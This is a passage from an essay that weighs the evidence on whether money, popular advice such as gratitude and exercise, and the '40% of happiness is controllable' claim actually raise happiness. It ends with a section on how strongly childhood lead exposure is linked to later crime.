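Money is the closest to an exception, because researchers have both large surveys and several ways to study what happens when people get more of it by chance. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers analysed data from 33,391 employed American adults, who reported how they felt when prompted at random moments on their phones. People with higher incomes felt better, by roughly the same amount for each doubling of income. Among the unhappiest fifth, this pattern stopped at about $100,000 a year.

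The differences were small. People with a household income of $250,000 were about five points happier on a 100-point scale than people with $15,000. That is about four doublings of income, so each doubling went with a little over one point, or roughly 0.08 standard deviations. These figures are only correlations, and healthy and confident people may find it easier both to earn money and to enjoy life.

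Lotteries avoid this problem. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw, and compared winners with players who had the same chance of winning. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by about 0.037 standard deviations, and the effect did not appear to fade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

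To compare this with the American survey, suppose a household with an income of $50,000 spreads its $100,000 over twenty years. This adds $5,000 a year, or 10%, which is about 0.14 of a doubling. The effect on life satisfaction is then 0.037 / 0.14, or about 0.26 standard deviations per doubling. If the household spends the money over ten years instead, the effect is about 0.14. Both figures are larger than the survey's 0.08 for daily mood, but life satisfaction usually rises more steeply with income than mood does. The lottery result points in the same direction as the correlation, and gives no reason to think that surveys greatly exaggerate the effect of income on life satisfaction.

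Large gifts have had similar results. Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn (2022) studied an experiment in which two wealthy donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries, while 100 others received nothing. The money made people happier, and the gains were three times as large in the poorer countries as in the richer ones. This roughly fits the pattern of equal gains per doubling, since a $10,000 gift doubles a year's income for someone who earns $10,000 but adds only a tenth for someone who earns $100,000. The study covered only six months, so it can't show whether the gains lasted longer.

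Joel McGuire, Caspar Kaiser and Anders Bach-Mortensen (2022) combined 45 studies of cash payments in low- and middle-income countries. After an average of two years, the payments had improved well-being and mental health by about 0.10 standard deviations.

Results from the United States are less encouraging. In the largest recent trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others received $50 a month. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Sarah Miller, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the larger payments greatly reduced stress at first, but the improvement didn't last. Mental health was no better after the first year. Physical health didn't improve either, and the benefit predicted by the correlation between income and health was far outside the trial's confidence intervals.

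The trial refutes the correlation more clearly for physical health than for mood. The payments raised household income by about 40%, or half a doubling, so the correlation in the survey of daily mood implies a gain of only about 0.04 standard deviations. Chance alone would typically produce a difference about that large between groups of this size, so the trial could have missed such a gain. It does rule out the large, lasting improvement many people expected.

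| Study | Extra money | Effect in standard deviations | Effect per doubling of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| American survey | Each doubling of income | 0.08 (mood) | 0.08 |
| Swedish lotteries | $100,000 | 0.037 (life satisfaction) | About 0.14 to 0.26 |
| American monthly payments | About 40% of income | No lasting gain (mental health) | Close to zero |
| Payments in poorer countries | Varied | 0.10 (well-being and mental health) | Not comparable |

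In other American trials, too, cash helped less than some people had expected. In a trial of 5,243 people living in poverty, Ania Jaroszewicz and colleagues gave some a single payment of $500 or $2,000 and others nothing. The recipients spent more for a few weeks but didn't report being any better off than the others, and on some measures they felt worse. In Baby's First Years, 1,000 low-income mothers receive either $333 or $20 a month. In 2025 the researchers reported that four years of the larger payments had not detectably improved the children's development, even though children from richer families usually do better.

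Someone who acted on the correlation between income and happiness would usually have been right to accept free money. They would have been wrong to expect it to transform their life, but the correlation is too small to suggest that it would. Suppose Maria could move from a job that pays $50,000 to one that pays $60,000. The raise is about a quarter of a doubling, so the survey predicts that her mood would improve by 0.02 standard deviations. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers point out that even a fourfold difference in income has less than a third of the effect of a headache. If the new job came with a worse commute, Maria would have good reason to keep her old one, even if the whole correlation were causal.

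### Popular advice

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn (2023) reviewed media articles about happiness and found that the five most common recommendations were to express gratitude, socialise, exercise, meditate and spend time in nature. They then looked for experiments with enough participants, none of whom had a clinical condition, and with an analysis plan registered in advance. Registering a plan stops researchers from trying several analyses and publishing whichever looks best.

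Of the hundreds of studies in the literature, only 57 met the review's standards. Gratitude exercises improved people's mood, at least briefly. There was also reasonable support for being more sociable, for instance by talking to strangers or acting more outgoing. The evidence for exercise, meditation and nature was weak, and few of the studies could show whether any benefit lasted.

The number of participants matters because the effects are probably small. A trial needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations, but many older experiments had a few dozen.

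In a second review, *How Can People Become Happier?* (2024), Folk and Dunn examined preregistered experiments on any strategy for increasing happiness. They found little support for several popular strategies, including random acts of kindness, but considered the evidence strong that giving money to disadvantaged people makes them happier. That conclusion fits the trials in poorer countries better than the recent American ones.

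*From happiness to meaning* (Akhter, Kumar and Shaheen, 2026) is more favourable, reporting consistently positive effects for gratitude, hope and resilience. But it includes surveys taken at a single point in time as well as trials, and confounding could explain why grateful people are happier in such surveys.

Hardly anyone has tested well whether exercise makes healthy people happier, so Folk and Dunn's results don't show that it fails to. Maria has a strong correlation and a plausible mechanism, but few good trials in people like her. If running is cheap and safe for her, it is still worth trying under the expected-value rule for uncertain bets. A health service would have a much weaker case for spending millions on running clubs to make people happier.

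### The 40% claim

Much popular advice relies on the claim that 40% of our happiness is under our control. The claim comes from a 2005 article by Sonja Lyubomirsky and colleagues, which attributed 50% of the differences in happiness between people to genes and 10% to circumstances. That left as much as 40% for "intentional activity", such as exercising or pursuing goals. *Easy as (Happiness) Pie?* (Brown and Rohrer, 2019) argues that the figure is unreliable and that, even if it were correct, it wouldn't show how much people can change.

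The 40% figure is unreliable because nobody measured it. Lyubomirsky and colleagues subtracted the other two shares from 100%, which attributes everything they left out to intentional activity. Part of the remainder is measurement error. If errors in people's answers account for 20% of the differences, the remainder falls from 40% to 20%. Brown and Rohrer also averaged the results of the three studies behind the genetic share and got about 61% instead of 50%, which reduces the remainder to 29% before allowing for measurement error.

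The three shares also overlap. Genes affect how inclined people are to exercise, so some of their influence may work through intentional activity. A trait can also be highly heritable and still respond to a change in someone's life. For example, genes explain much of the variation in intelligence between people, yet education still raises it.

The share of variance in happiness that a factor explains depends on how much people currently differ in that factor, so it doesn't measure how much happier they could become by doing something new. Suppose a method raises anyone's happiness by 2 points, and everything else about people produces a variance of 3. If a proportion p of the population uses the method, it adds 4p(1 − p) to the variance.

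- If 1% use it, it explains about 1% of the differences in happiness.
- If half use it, it explains 25%.
- If everybody uses it, it explains nothing, because people no longer differ in whether they use it.

The method adds 2 points for each user in all three cases. So a strategy might work very well even if it explains hardly any of today's differences. One that explains a lot might bring little further gain, because most people already follow it.

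The same reasoning applies to the 10% attributed to circumstances, which people sometimes cite as evidence that circumstances hardly matter. If a survey includes few people in severe poverty, poverty will explain little of the variation in its results, however miserable it makes those few. Trials of cash payments avoid this problem because they measure what happens when circumstances change.

### Lead and crime

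A correlation can be badly exaggerated and still point to the right action, as with lead and crime. Lead damages children's brains, and children in many countries breathed in a lot of it when cars ran on leaded petrol. In 2000 the economist Rick Nevin reported that the rise and fall of lead in American petrol matched the rise and fall of violent crime about two decades later, and explained about 90% of the variation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two quantities that each rise and fall once will match closely if a researcher can choose the delay between them.

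Later researchers compared places and people exposed to less lead with those exposed to more. Jessica Wolpaw Reyes (2007) used differences in how quickly American states got rid of leaded petrol, and attributed 56% of the fall in violent crime in the 1990s to the change. But a study of 553 New Zealanders found only a weak link between childhood lead exposure and later offending. The participants grew up in a city where rich and poor children had similar exposure, so poverty was less likely to confound the comparison.

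Anthony Higney, Nick Hanley and Mirko Moro (2022) combined 542 estimates from 24 studies in *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis*. They found signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals publish large effects more readily than small ones. After correcting for it, they estimated that a 1% increase in lead raises crime by about 0.09%. If that held for large changes too, an 80% fall in lead would reduce crime by

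1 − 0.2^0.09 = 0.13,

or about 13%. Their own calculations suggest that falling exposure accounts for between 7% and 28% of the decline in American homicide. The range is wide, but even the top of it is well below what the early correlations implied.

Researchers can't give children lead at random, so these figures depend on observational evidence. The closest thing to a trial comes from North Carolina, where children qualified for intensive help if two blood tests showed high levels of lead. Stephen Billings and Kevin Schnepel (2018) compared children whose second test was above the limit with those just below it. The children who qualified later behaved less antisocially and did better at school. However, the help included advice on nutrition and medical care as well as removing lead from homes, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of lead.

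A government that banned leaded petrol because of the early correlations between lead and crime would have made the right decision, since lead also harms children's intelligence and health. But it would have been a mistake to expect the ban to remove most violent crime and to cut other efforts to prevent crime as a result.
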